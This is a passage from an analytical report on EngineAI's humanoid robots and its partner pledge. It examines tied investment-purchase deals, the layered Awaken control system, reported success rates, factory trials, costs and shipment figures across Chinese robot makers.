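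EngineAI hopes to become the Android or iOS of humanoids, but phone developers could reach millions of people who already owned a phone. Someone who writes an application for the T800 can sell it only to the few organisations that own one, unless they persuade a customer to buy the robot too. Developers therefore have reason to wait until more organisations own the robot, while potential buyers wait for more applications.

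EngineAI can partly answer this doubt. The simpler level of its SDK could let a warehouse software engineer develop for humanoids without first becoming a roboticist, and the promised courses and borrowed robots should help. EngineAI may also need far fewer developers than a phone platform does. A phone app often earns very little from each user, whereas a robot application that works in one factory may be worth a lot to every similar factory. A few hundred capable teams could be enough to show whether the idea works.

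AI may also let each developer do more. Wang Xingxing said in August that AI coding programs already write many simple learning algorithms for robots with quite good results. Unitree is working on a cycle in which an AI model writes control code, tests it in simulation and then on a real robot, and revises it after people or other models score the result. This would ease a shortage of programmers more than a shortage of people who know a trade. The slowest part of Zhang's process would remain largely unchanged, because someone still has to test the robot at the customer's site, and the robot moves no faster than before.

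The number of developers is therefore a weaker reason for doubt than the time and money they need to reach a paying customer. Funding can support partners during that time if they are free to spend it on development.

### An investment with an order attached

Wang Han is concerned that some of them may not be free to do so. In November, Hu's article *智元扩圈，宇树入局* (胡, 2026) reported that the robot makers AgiBot and Unitree were expanding their investments in smaller companies while other investors were becoming more cautious. Some people in the industry told Hu that such investments may be tied to purchases. According to Wang Han, the arrangement is fairly healthy if a company buys at market prices, but if the two sides agreed on a total purchase amount before the investment, the investor is probably using the investment to drive sales.

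A tied purchase is one that two parties agree on as a condition of an investment between them. In a hypothetical example, a robot maker invests 10 million yuan in a partner in exchange for shares, and the partner must buy robots from the maker for 8 million yuan. The robots cost the maker 5 million yuan to build.

The maker pays 10 million yuan, receives 8 million back and spends 5 million building the robots, so it ends up with 7 million yuan less in cash. It still reports 8 million yuan of revenue and a gross profit of 3 million. The partner has the robots and 2 million yuan left for salaries, testing and everything else. At the T800's starting price, 8 million yuan would buy 44 robots, many more than a small team needs to develop its first application.

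Now suppose the maker invests the same 10 million without any condition. The partner decides it needs robots worth 1.6 million yuan, about nine T800s, and pays the market price. It could also have bought fewer, waited a year or chosen another maker's robot. The table compares both cases with a sale to a customer the maker has not invested in.

| Invented example, in millions of yuan | Tied purchase | Investment without a condition | Sale to an outside customer |
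|---|---|---|---|
| Maker invests | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Maker's revenue | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Cost of building the robots | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Change in maker's cash | −7 | −9.4 | +3 |
| Cash left with the partner | 2 | 8.4 | not applicable |

The tied purchase and the outside sale produce the same revenue and gross profit, but the tied purchase leaves the maker with 10 million yuan less cash. In return, the maker owns shares in the partner, which may turn out to be valuable. Accounting rules can require it to deduct any overpayment for the shares from revenue, though valuing a young start-up involves a lot of guesswork. To repeat the 8 million yuan of revenue next year, the maker may have to find another partner and invest again.

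The partner in the tied deal may pay the market price for each robot and still buy 35 that it has no use for. The second deal is healthier because the partner chooses how many to buy, so its order gives some evidence of how useful the robots are.

Outside funds could make such a deal harder to recognise. If a fund, instead of the maker, put up the 10 million yuan in the example and the partner still had to buy the robots, the maker would gain 3 million yuan in cash, as in an ordinary sale, and the fund would carry the risk. No report of EngineAI's pledge mentions a purchase requirement, and the Engine Plan lends robots to partners, which reduces their need to buy them.

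Other reports suggest that Wang Han was describing a real practice, though they rely largely on anonymous accounts. The magazine Caijing found that tying investments to purchases is fairly common among companies that collect robot data, according to a summary by Phoenix Technology, *没交货也能做出数百万元订单？* (2026). One data collector, under a pseudonym, described a deal worth several million yuan in which one side bought hardware and the other bought data. The two sides transferred money to each other, but neither delivered anything.

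In September, Ye (叶, 2026) reported in *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？* a robot company founder's complaint that some competitors create "false, unsustainable" revenue through deals with local governments, investors and suppliers. An industry insider told Ye that in one version, a robot company and a local government jointly set up a centre for collecting training data. The company sells robots to the centre, records the revenue, and later buys the data back for a much smaller sum. Another person in the industry saw the data centres' purchases as part of a young industry's search for a method that works. The article does not mention EngineAI.

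Wang Han told Hu that car companies and their suppliers had also made arrangements like these tied purchases, especially when a company's own venture capital arm was the investor. He thought the underlying cause was a shortage of real customers, and he expected the practice to be limited to one stage of the industry's development. He also saw ordinary reasons for a robot maker to invest. Some start-ups' existing shares had become cheaper, and some makers had raised more money than their main business currently needed.

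### What an investor can gain besides sales

Cai Bingzhen, head of the High-Tech Robotics Industry Research Institute, is more favourable in Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers Boost Industrial Investment to Support Embodied AI Partners* (2026). Cai argues that embodied AI is still at an early stage and that supporting partners helps the industry and its supply chain develop. Cai said this before the article and was speaking about such support in general. The argument fits small companies that build applications, because banks and ordinary investors may not want to wait until humanoids sell in large numbers, while a robot maker has its own reason to keep such companies alive.

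This is a good argument for paying partners, but it does not answer Wang Han, who objected to a particular condition, not to investment itself. The 10 million yuan in the example would help a young company much more if the company could spend all of it on what it needed.

A former employee of an investment institution gave Hu a different defence. Humanoid makers need good hands, which are among the hardest parts to build, and high-quality data to improve their models. By owning shares in companies that supply these, a robot maker can secure parts and skills that its main business depends on, and profit if those suppliers succeed. Others in the industry pointed to Nvidia, which created large-scale demand for its products by building an ecosystem around them that kept developers on its platform.

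However, a robot maker that invests in a supplier of robotic hands and then buys those hands adds to the supplier's revenue, not its own. The partners that EngineAI wants to support might instead buy robots from EngineAI, so the argument about key parts supports only a small part of the pledge. Zhao's point about a long-term stake is more relevant, but it would apply equally to a partner with no obligation to buy anything.

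Some investors have become stricter about orders. One told Huxiu that start-ups must now separate framework agreements and letters of intent from formal contracts, accepted deliveries and money received. This investor checked one company's orders, worth several hundred million yuan on paper, and ruled out more than 80 percent. Yet a tied purchase could pass all these checks, because the contract is real, the robots arrive and the partner pays, so an investor would also have to ask where the partner got the money. Shen looks instead for customers who have worked out their costs and choose to order more robots. A repeat order funded by the partner's own customers is much better evidence of demand than a first order funded by the maker's investment.

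## What the robots can do at work so far

Customers order more robots if the first one was worth its price. That depends on how often it succeeds, how fast it works, how long it runs and how often somebody has to help it. Endurance is worth little if the robot drops one part in ten, but EngineAI has stressed it in its marketing. When the company began taking orders for the T800 in December 2025, it pitched the robot as stronger than most adult workers, with more endurance, at about a third of the cost, according to *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’*.

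### How Awaken works

EngineAI launched its control system, Awaken, at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. Bohu Finance reported that chief technology officer Li Liyun divides it into five layers, from fastest to slowest. While a robot works, S1 provides reflexes, S2 controls movement and S3 reasons about the task. S4 (collective learning) and S5 (self-evolution) are supposed to improve the whole system over time, using experience from real robots.

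The reasoning part interprets the scene and works out what to do. Weng says it runs twice a second, while movement control runs 100 times a second. EngineAI keeps them separate because a large model needs time to compute, and a two-legged robot that had to wait for it would fall over. By a rough calculation, an adult-height rigid body that starts to tip will more than double its lean in half a second. The lean hardly changes in a hundredth of a second, so a controller that acts that often can correct it while it is still small.

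Suppose the T800 is carrying a parcel to a desk and somebody bumps into the robot. The reasoning layer has already chosen the desk and passed that goal to the fast layers, so they take a step to recover and keep walking towards the desk without waiting for new instructions. If a colleague has moved the desk, the robot may walk towards the old spot for half a second or longer before the reasoning layer updates the goal. That delay is harmless in an office but matters more beside a moving conveyor belt.

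*WholeBodyWAM* (2026), a paper on controlling a humanoid's whole body, describes a growing line of work that uses the same basic split, in which a high-level model issues commands and a separate controller carries them out. The design helps a robot stay upright while it computes. The T800 climbed stairs and walked down slopes in public in August. The design alone can't ensure that a robot chooses the right action.

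The T800 uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. EngineAI says the model runs on the robot itself, with no connection to a data centre. That would suit a factory with a poor network, or a manufacturer that doesn't want pictures of its production line to leave the building.

The upper two layers, S4 and S5, are harder to assess. EngineAI presented a self-improvement agent, Awaken-RSI, at the November conference, but Bohu Finance reported no test results for it. Collective learning also needs many robots at work to learn from, so both layers are mostly a plan for now.

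### EngineAI's own test results

In real-robot tests of a foundation model called Awaken-HI, the success rate rose from 56.7 percent with 5,000 hours of human movement data to 90 percent with 50,000 hours. This is the most informative result EngineAI has released. Bohu Finance describes the tests only as the "corresponding" ones (相应真机测试). It does not name the tasks, give the number of attempts, or mention whether EngineAI changed the objects, their positions or the lighting between attempts.

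The success rates of 56.7 and 90 percent could come from as few as 30 attempts with each version of the system, with 17 successes for the first and 27 for the second. EngineAI may have run more. If it ran only 30 with each, the improvement is still probably real, because chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a hundred times. The final success rate would be much less certain. It could be anywhere from about 75 to 97 percent, so the robot might fail as often as one time in four or as rarely as one time in thirty.

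Outside research makes it plausible that more training data lowered EngineAI's failure rate, which fell by about three quarters with ten times the data. *WholeBodyWAM* drew on more than 4,000 hours of whole-body movement from 11 sources, including human videos and other robots. More of this training consistently improved the humanoid's control in later tasks and reduced the amount of data needed from the target robot. EngineAI's two measurements can't show whether another tenfold increase, to 500,000 hours, would help as much.

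EngineAI also says that the model began to combine abilities in ways its training had not covered. This would be valuable to partners because a robot that had learned to open a cupboard and lift a box, for example, could take a box out of a cupboard without new recordings. Bohu Finance gives no example of such a combination, so outsiders cannot tell how extensive this ability is.

EngineAI's new behaviour foundation model, EngineAI-BFM, covers many kinds of movement, so developers don't have to build a separate controller for each. EngineAI trained it on nearly 5,000 hours of human movement in five categories. The company says the model works on both the PM01 and the T800 and lets a robot carry more than 35 kilograms stably.

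That is a respectable amount of data for a model of this kind, though not a record. *Movens-Zero* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 10,000 hours of humanoid movement extracted from human videos. The collection in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has 102 million frames at 50 frames a second, or about 570 hours. According to the same paper, such data should not be judged by size alone, because the benefit of adding more depends critically on how varied the movements are. Thousands of hours of walking, for example, would do little to help a robot crouch under a machine. Bohu Finance does not list EngineAI's five categories, which could be broad or narrow.

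The 35-kilogram load figure also comes without test conditions. It presumably applies to the T800, since the PM01 is a lightweight machine. A logistics partner would need to know how far the robot carried the load, on what kind of floor, and how many times before something overheated or slipped. A rigid box held against the chest is also much easier to carry than a half-empty sack of the same weight.

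EngineAI reports that its navigation system, which handles stairs, escalators, crowds and bright light, has run stably for over 200 hours in total, or about 25 eight-hour days for one robot. Even if nothing went wrong in those 200 hours, the true failure rate could still be as high as one every 67 hours, or about one every eight working days. That rate might be acceptable for an inspection robot in a fenced-off plant, but not for a robot next to an escalator full of people.

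### The 98 percent claim from August

EngineAI reported its highest success rate earlier, in August, when it said that Awaken could exceed 98 percent on "long-horizon" actions (tasks with many steps) after only two hours of deployment and fine-tuning on a real robot. Awaken does this by combining a VLA model with a world-action model (WAM), which both predicts how a scene will change and chooses the movement. Weng's article doesn't give the tasks, number of attempts or variations for this figure either.

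The 98 percent is impressive if it refers to whole tasks. In a ten-step task where any mistake ruins the result, each step would have to succeed 99.8 percent of the time. If the figure refers to single steps, the robot would finish that task only 82 percent of the time.

Other makers need much longer to get there. Yicai's *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工* (2026) describes a reporter's October visit to a car-parts factory in Hangzhou that works with Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker. Leju's chief executive, Chang Lin, said that a general model may start with an accuracy of only 30 to 40 percent. Leju then trains a specialised model on more than a thousand hours of real-robot data, and adds another few hundred hours to reach about 95 percent. To improve further, it needs data from robots already at work.

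Ke Zhendong, Leju's executive vice-president, said it is very easy to get one skill above 95 percent in a standard, controlled setting with enough data. People walking past, machine noise and changing light make a factory harder. Ke was not talking about EngineAI, but his account agrees with what Wang Xingxing of Unitree says about robots in fixed settings. EngineAI may have found a far quicker method, but a controlled setting seems the likelier explanation for the 98 percent.

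It would also explain how EngineAI could report success rates of over 98 percent in August and 90 percent in November without its robots getting worse. The August robot had two hours of tuning, probably for the same task EngineAI tested it on, while the November tests may have been harder or more varied. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the success rate a partner would see at a customer's site.

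### The T800 at Luxshare and Duolun

The robots' job at Luxshare's Suzhou factory, fetching materials, is one that people would recognise as work. Tao's report, which relies on Zhao's speech, doesn't give the robots' hours, the number of deliveries, their speed compared with a worker's, or how often staff step in. These figures do not appear to be public.

Zhao's description could fit a robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day by itself or one that makes a few a week with an engineer walking behind it. Luxshare is also an investor in EngineAI, so it may put up with problems that would lead another customer to return the robot.

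The case shows that engineers can connect a T800 to a factory's ordering system, as any logistics partner would have to do, but it doesn't show that the job requires a robot with legs. Many plants already move materials across flat floors on wheeled carts, which are more stable than a walking robot. A humanoid has to justify its extra cost by handling materials at each end of the trip, such as lifting a box off a shelf and setting it down beside a machine, or by reaching places a cart can't. A useful test would therefore compare the robot with a cart as well as a worker.

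Tao gives no performance figures for Duolun Technology's traffic and road-safety applications, one of which helps pupils get to school safely. These applications require little use of the robot's hands, the weakest part of most humanoids. The human shape is also useful here, because drivers and children already know what a raised palm means.

A mistake in a road-safety lesson does almost no harm, and the robot can start again. Directing cars can be riskier, depending on whether the robot makes its own decisions. If it only repeats the traffic lights' signals with its arms, the task is close to a dance routine timed by data from the lights. If it decides by itself when to stop the cars, a failure rate of one in a hundred would be far too high. It is unclear from Zhao's remarks which of these Duolun's robot does, or whether a police officer stands beside it.

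EngineAI's stage demonstrations add a little evidence. At the World Robot Conference, a T800 picked up small gifts and tossed them to visitors, and a PM01 patrolled through a dense crowd. In November, a robot scooped popcorn into a container. Each demonstration shows that a robot can do the task at least once with its engineers nearby. Tossing a gift also doesn't require much precision, because the visitor can adjust to catch it.

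### Figures from other factories

Some other makers have published more. Xiaomi, the phone and car company, uses its own humanoid to fit nuts at a station in its car factory. In March it reported that the robot had run for three hours without human control, with a 90.2 percent success rate and a 76-second cycle. By July the success rate had reached 98 percent, one percentage point below the human level, according to Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*.

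At 76 seconds a cycle, the robot would run 142 cycles in three hours. With a 90.2 percent success rate, it would fail about 14 times, or once every 13 minutes, and somebody would have to stay close by. With a 98 percent success rate at the same speed, it would fail about once an hour. That is a big improvement in four months, and one attendant could probably look after several such robots. But a person succeeds 99 percent of the time, so the robot would still make twice as many mistakes. Xiaomi is the robot's maker, its customer and the only source of the figures.

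Leju's robots at a car-parts factory in Hangzhou have the fullest public record. The factory's owner, Zhaofeng (兆丰股份), uses 15 of Leju's Kuavo humanoids to load parts at 15 stations. According to Yicai, they succeed 98 percent of the time with more than ten kinds of small part that have inner diameters of 80 to 120 millimetres. They have run for about 1,000 hours and helped produce over 60,000 parts. A robot takes more than 30 seconds to bend down, grasp a part, carry it to the line and put it down.

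Zhaofeng and Leju chose loading as the robots' job because it was simple. Kong Aixiang, Zhaofeng's chairman, had expected to unpack the robots, charge them and switch them on like phones, but at first they couldn't stand or hold anything. Just learning to grasp the parts took about 15,000 practice attempts, while engineers kept adjusting the force and the model.

If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each has worked for about 67 hours, or a little over eight full shifts, and handled roughly one part a minute. At a 98 percent success rate, each robot would fail about once every 50 minutes, and with all 15 working, there would be a failure every three or four minutes. Yicai doesn't report what happens after a failure. A robot that picks up the dropped part and tries again would cause little disruption, but one that stops the line until an engineer arrives could wipe out the savings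 from all the others.

Zhaofeng has a joint venture with Leju, so it is not a neutral customer. Still, its chairman spoke openly about the early failures and slow speed, which makes the account more believable than a press release that gives only a success rate.

The robot maker AgiBot has deployed more robots but published less about how they perform. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that its G2 robots had joined the tablet production lines of Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer. In November dozens more began loading phones into test stations at Lens Technology, according to Ziniu News's *智元与蓝思科技达成战略合作* (2026). The G2 has two arms but moves on wheels, so it avoids the problem of balancing on legs. The article names the tests but gives no success rates or speeds, and it reports that wider use depends on the two companies getting the whole process to run.

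| Robot and workplace | Success rate | Time per cycle | Running time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngineAI T800, Luxshare (Tao) | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| EngineAI T800 and PM01, Duolun (Tao) | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Xiaomi humanoid, own car factory (Christa) | 90.2%, later 98% | 76 seconds (March) | 3 hours (March run) | none during the March run |
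| Leju Kuavo, Zhaofeng (Yicai) | 98% | over 30 seconds | about 1,000 hours | not given |
| AgiBot G2, Lens Technology (Ziniu News) | not given | not given | not given | not given |

### Speed and cost

A robot with a success rate of 98 percent can still be expensive. The headline of Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026) described humanoids in electronics factories in June as slower than workers and more expensive than robot arms. Zhaofeng's chairman wants to cut the loading time to 15 seconds within a year or even six months. If that works, he expects the robots to save enough on labour to cover their cost in about three to four years.

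At today's speed, a robot does about half as much work in the same time, so it would need at least six to eight years. By then its maker will have replaced it with several better models.

EngineAI's claim that its robots do the work at a third of the cost of labour runs into the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year and that a T800 bought for 180,000 yuan lasts three years without repairs. The robot then costs 60,000 yuan a year, so to meet the claim it would have to replace 180,000 yuan of labour a year, or 1.8 workers. If those workers have eight-hour days and the robot works at half their speed, it would need about 29 hours a day. If it lasted five years, it would need a little over 17 hours a day, which is possible.

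The claim therefore depends on how long the robot lasts and how many hours it can work, and nobody outside EngineAI knows either for a machine that only began shipping in June. A slow robot can still be worth buying if it works through the night. Kong Chenhuan, Zhaofeng's general manager, passed on an idea from the factory's engineers, who spend two to three hours of the working day adjusting machines when production switches to a new part. If robots could adjust the machines at more than 20 stations while the factory was closed, the plant would gain that time for production, even if the robots were slow.

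### New objects and new places

All of these factory robots see the same few objects in the same place every day. Researchers can measure how much a robot's success depends on this repetition by training it in one kind of scene and testing it in another. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises a November 2026 project that is closely comparable to EngineAI's because it used the same amount of human data. Researchers trained a world-action model on 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, then on robot data.

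On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the model succeeded 92.08 percent of the time when both training and test scenes were tidy. When it trained in tidy scenes but the test scenes varied at random, for instance with clutter on the table or different lighting, the rate fell to 68.88 percent, although its training had also included 50,000 hours of footage of people in ordinary surroundings.

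For the five engineers with the parcel robot, this difference determines whether they have a usable product or only a demonstration. Out of 50 parcels a day, the robot would fail to deliver four at the first success rate and about 16 at the second. With 16 failures a day, the receptionist would probably deliver those parcels by hand and ask the engineers to take the robot away.

Those tests took place in simulation, which simplifies friction and leaves out motor heating. RoboChallenge tests models on real machines, in 30 everyday tasks such as putting objects in place. In January 2026 the leading model was Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, which succeeded 50.33 percent of the time (China Daily, 2026). It had just overtaken pi0.5, a well-known model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The best models have very likely improved in the ten months since. But the figure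 is a useful check on the results makers report from tests they designed themselves, because the companies competing on RoboChallenge didn't choose the tasks.

Neither test used EngineAI's models. Awaken-HI may perform better than the model used in the simulated tests when conditions change, since EngineAI's recordings cover the whole body and the company tested on real robots. EngineAI would have to publish separate success rates for familiar and new conditions to show whether it does.

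The gap is partly due to a lack of suitable data. Wang Song chairs the technical committee of OpenLET, an open-source robotics community to which Zhaofeng has donated data from its robots. Wang told Yicai that, as a rule of thumb, simulation and data collected without a robot bring a model to 30 to 60 points out of 100, and practice in a training centre brings it to about 80. Getting close to 90 takes data from real workplaces, because a laboratory can't recreate the oil stains, odd lighting and badly placed parts of a production line. Li Bo of the OpenAtom Foundation, which hosts OpenLET, estimated that a model that generalises broadly needs tens of millions of hours of real physical interaction, and that about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide.

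Both have a reason to stress the value of shared workplace data, and the points are figurative, not measured. EngineAI's result suggests that recordings of people can replace some of the robot data. Even so, the Zhaofeng robots have come closest to doing regular work, and they got there by practising one movement thousands of times for one customer.

### What a partner could build now

With today's robots, a partner could build an application for a job that stays in one place and involves a small range of similar objects, if a person is nearby to handle failures. Loading machines and fetching materials are two such jobs. The partner should expect months of training at the first site and choose a customer who cares more about covering night shifts or vacancies than about speed.

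Inspection rounds also look promising, because the robot mainly walks, looks and reports, and it can retake a blurred picture of a gauge. Kong Aixiang wants to try Zhaofeng's robots on inspections next. Teaching, reception and entertainment require even less dexterity, though they may also bring in less money.

Adjusting machines at night suits a humanoid because speed hardly matters, but it is a harder case because someone would have to trust the robot with fine settings on expensive equipment unsupervised. The published success rates do not support that yet. They also do not support using the robots as general helpers in homes or shops, where every kitchen and shelf is different, or in any job where one failure in fifty could hurt someone. For now, the robots are also too slow for piecework that has to be done at a person's speed, at least judging by the speeds reported from Zhaofeng.

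Partners can also change the job to suit the robot. The five engineers could give the receptionist identical boxes with handles. The receptionist puts each parcel into a box, the robot carries the box to a fixed shelf on the right floor, and people collect their parcels there. The robot then never has to grasp an unfamiliar object or find room on a crowded desk. This product is less impressive but much more likely to work. A second office building could use the same boxes and shelves, although the robot would have to learn the new route.

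The team should test the robot under the customer's own conditions before the customer pays for it. If the robot completes 149 deliveries in a row without a failure, the team can be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate there is above 98 percent. At Zhaofeng's pace of one part a minute, the test would take about two and a half hours. EngineAI and Luxshare could run one on the T800 and publish the result, including how many times somebody had to help.

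## Whether EngineAI can attract developers and customers

Even if the T800 did well in such a test, a partner could build on another company's robot. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and the larger ones are also trying to attract developers.

### Why developers and customers wait for each other

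A developer does most of the work before the first sale, so how fast it recovers its costs depends heavily on the number of possible buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five engineers spend 1 million yuan adapting their parcel software to one maker's robot. They license it for 10,000 yuan per robot a year, and one robot in ten uses it. If customers own 400 of these robots, the engineers earn 400,000 yuan a year and recover their costs in two and a half years. If customers own 5,500, they earn 5.5 million and recover their costs in a little over two months.

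Customers have a similar reason to prefer a popular robot. An office manager who buys one with twenty tested applications can give it other work if the parcel job disappears, and can probably find someone to repair it more easily. Applications attract buyers and buyers attract developers, so a maker with few applications and few buyers is at a disadvantage. PwC China's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) describes a similar problem across the whole robot industry, in which supply and demand hold each other back.

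A maker can try to break this deadlock by paying developers to come before the customers do, which is the commercial logic of EngineAI's pledge. If EngineAI gave the five engineers a robot and technical help worth 600,000 yuan, their own costs would fall to 400,000 yuan, which they could recover in a year with only 400 robots in use. That is still much slower than the two months they would need with the more popular robot, but a large market also attracts competitors. If ten teams sold parcel software for that robot and shared the income equally, each would need almost two years. So a supported team with a small market to itself could do better, at least at first.

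The example also assumes that the engineers sell to people who already own a robot. This is true of phone apps, and perhaps of dance routines or teaching packages for humanoids. A factory that wants materials moved usually has no humanoid yet and would buy the robot and the software together. For that customer, the number of robots already in use matters less than the price, the reliability and whether the maker will still sell spare parts in five years. EngineAI's small size is therefore less of a handicap in factories than in schools and laboratories.

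### How many robots EngineAI has shipped

Zhang compared the makers using 2025 shipment figures from the research firm Omdia, as cited in Unitree's prospectus. EngineAI shipped about 400 robots, AgiBot 5,168 and Unitree, after an adjustment, more than 5,500. Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments worldwide, according to Jiemian's *China's AgiBot; expands overseas; topping global humanoid robot shipments*, so EngineAI's share was around 3 percent. The EngineAI figure comes through a competitor's prospectus, but it fits EngineAI's own statement, relayed by Dina, that it went from one test machine in 2024 to "hundreds" of PM01s in 2025.

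For 2026 there is no agreed total even for the whole industry. These are the published counts for the first half of the year:

| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | World | nearly 25,000 |
| IDC | China | more than 19,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | over 30,000 |
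| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | China | more than 40,000 |

The IDC figures come from a September article by Yicai. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the alliance's count alongside those of Counterpoint and Smart Analytics, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the committee's. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, such as whether a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid, or whether a robot counts when it leaves the factory or when a customer accepts it. The trackers differ even about single companies. Counterpoint credits Unitree with more than 7,000 robots and Smart Analytics with about 5,900. The three research firms' counts are fairly close to each other, while the two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which have some reason to favor large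 numbers. The range of 19,000 to 25,000 therefore seems safer to use.

EngineAI is not among the leaders in Counterpoint's or IDC's rankings. Counterpoint puts AgiBot first, with about 9,700 robots shipped in the first half of 2026, followed by Unitree, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju, according to Phoenix Technology's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). Leju shipped 650, so on Counterpoint's definitions EngineAI shipped no more than that. The limit is approximate, because IDC names Booster Robotics among the leading makers and Counterpoint's top five leaves it out. EngineAI could have shipped 500 robots, more than in all of 2025, and still have missed the list. The T800 only began shipping in June, so EngineAI's shipments should be higher in the second half of the year.

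### Orders and factory capacity

EngineAI appears to have far more orders than deliveries. By January 2026 it had annual framework orders worth more than 500 million yuan for patrols and inspections, guiding visitors and shoppers, and manufacturing. A framework order sets out intended purchases, which the customer may make in stages, in part or not at all, so Zhang warned against treating the 500 million yuan as revenue.

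If the 400 robots of 2025 were all PM01s at today's price, they brought in about 35 million yuan. The framework orders are worth 500 million yuan, roughly 14 times as much. To deliver that value in robots alone, EngineAI would have to ship about 2,800 T800s or 5,700 PM01s at list price. Even if it reached Counterpoint's limit of 650 robots in the first half of 2026 and all of them were T800s, which is impossible given the June start, its sales came to less than 120 million yuan. At least three quarters of the order value was probably still undelivered in July, unless the orders include a lot of software and services.

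EngineAI has far more factory capacity than it has needed so far. In its press release for the Shenzhen plant, EngineAI (2026) announced "10,000-unit scalable delivery capability" but did not say over what period. The company says the line can finish a humanoid every 15 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year of eight-hour shifts. The line could match EngineAI's 2025 shipments in 100 hours. The company also has a second plant in Zhengzhou.

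Zhao was more modest in January, when he said that EngineAI had prepared to make 4,000 to 5,000 robots in 2026. That number would fit the framework orders if the robots sold for an average of 100,000 to 125,000 yuan each. But he also named an ideal production target of 30,000 to 50,000 for 2027 and 2028. Dina wrote in June that EngineAI's supply was real but demand for its robots was unproven, and the figures since then give no reason to change that judgement. Spare capacity does help partners, because EngineAI can lend them robots without making paying customers wait.

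When Zhang asked about the slow sales, an EngineAI representative replied that the company puts working technology first and commercialises steadily. It prefers to work closely with core customers and improve the robots in real use before expanding. This policy is sensible for a machine that needs months of adjustment at each site, and it agrees with what Zhao said in August at a discussion among robot makers. According to Sina Finance's *万台交付关口，具身智能机器人面临这几重现实卡点* (2026), he said that a model with a 99 percent success rate fails seriously once every hundred tasks, which customers cannot accept, and that the industry needs 99.99 percent. At that rate, a robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day would fail about once every hundred days instead of once a day.

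The reply is harder to reconcile with the factories, because a company that meant to perfect its robots with a few customers first would not obviously need a production line for 10,000. EngineAI may be preparing for demand it expects soon, as its competitors are. But choosing core customers over volume also leaves few robots for the outside developers whom the Engine Plan is trying to recruit.

The pledge is very large compared with these sales. One billion yuan would buy about 5,560 T800s, roughly 14 times EngineAI's 2025 shipments. The comparison shows only the size of the sum, since nobody has described the support as a plan to buy robots.

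### Who buys humanoid robots

Research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres still accounted for 69 percent of humanoid shipments in China in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent in 2025, according to IDC. The share going to other buyers nearly doubled, to 31 percent, or about 5,900 robots.

Nearly all the leading makers in the world market are Chinese. Counterpoint's breakdown by use shows that entertainment, research, education and data collection together took over 60 percent of the 22,000 robots shipped worldwide in the first half. Guiding visitors and shoppers took about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent. The world's factories and warehouses therefore took roughly 4,000 robots in six months, and some of those will be for trials. The shipment count doesn't distinguish robots that work every day from those that sit unused.

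Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Rizhao News's *5家企业、3维评估、4类场景* (2026). These sales also bring Unitree developers, because university students write software for the robots in their laboratories, and some will later start companies and use the robot they know. IDC found that this market is spreading from universities to vocational colleges and to AI lessons in schools, so the next group of developers may be younger. EngineAI is trying to get into the same classrooms with courses and donated robots, but it is several years and several thousand robots behind Unitree.

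These buyers also prefer small robots. Yang (杨, 2026) reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* that AgiBot's X2 and Unitree's G1 still dominate this demand despite new competitors, partly because their developer tools are mature. EngineAI's PM01 has to compete with both.

EngineAI has a better chance of attracting customers with the T800, its full-size robot. UBTECH, another Shenzhen maker, sold 1,079 full-size robots in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The average was about 760,000 yuan each, more than four times the T800's starting price. UBTECH's figure may include extra equipment and installation, and the cheapest T800 may lack things that a factory needs. Even so, a partner whose customer has a limited budget would have reason to try the T800.

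A low price won't be enough to attract customers if the robot isn't useful. Xu Lei, who runs the robot business of JD.com, the online retailer that invested in EngineAI, said at the August discussion that JD had sold 10,000 humanoids in 2026 by 20 August. But people who look at a robot on the site are far less likely to buy it than people who look at a phone, and those who do buy a robot seldom buy another. Many households ask about robots, but most orders come from universities, specialised industries and businesses. Repeat purchases are naturally rare for a new and expensive product that people don't replace every year, but their rarity is a worse sign among businesses, which would order more if the first robot had paid for itself.

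Jiao Jichao, a vice-president of UBTECH, disagreed with Zhao, saying that not every business needs an extremely reliable robot. Many instead calculate how long a robot will take to earn back its purchase and maintenance costs. He said makers should start with simple jobs and improve their robots from there. On this view, a robot that fails once an hour can be worth buying if it is cheap and a worker is already nearby.

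AgiBot's work at Longcheer suggests that orders might grow quickly once a robot has succeeded at a job. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks each, the company told China Daily (*Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). If that is typical, the first robot in a factory costs more to deploy than later ones, and a partner that completes the first setup could sell the next ten quickly. The copies did the same kind of work in the same kind of factory, so they don't show that the robot would learn a different job as fast.

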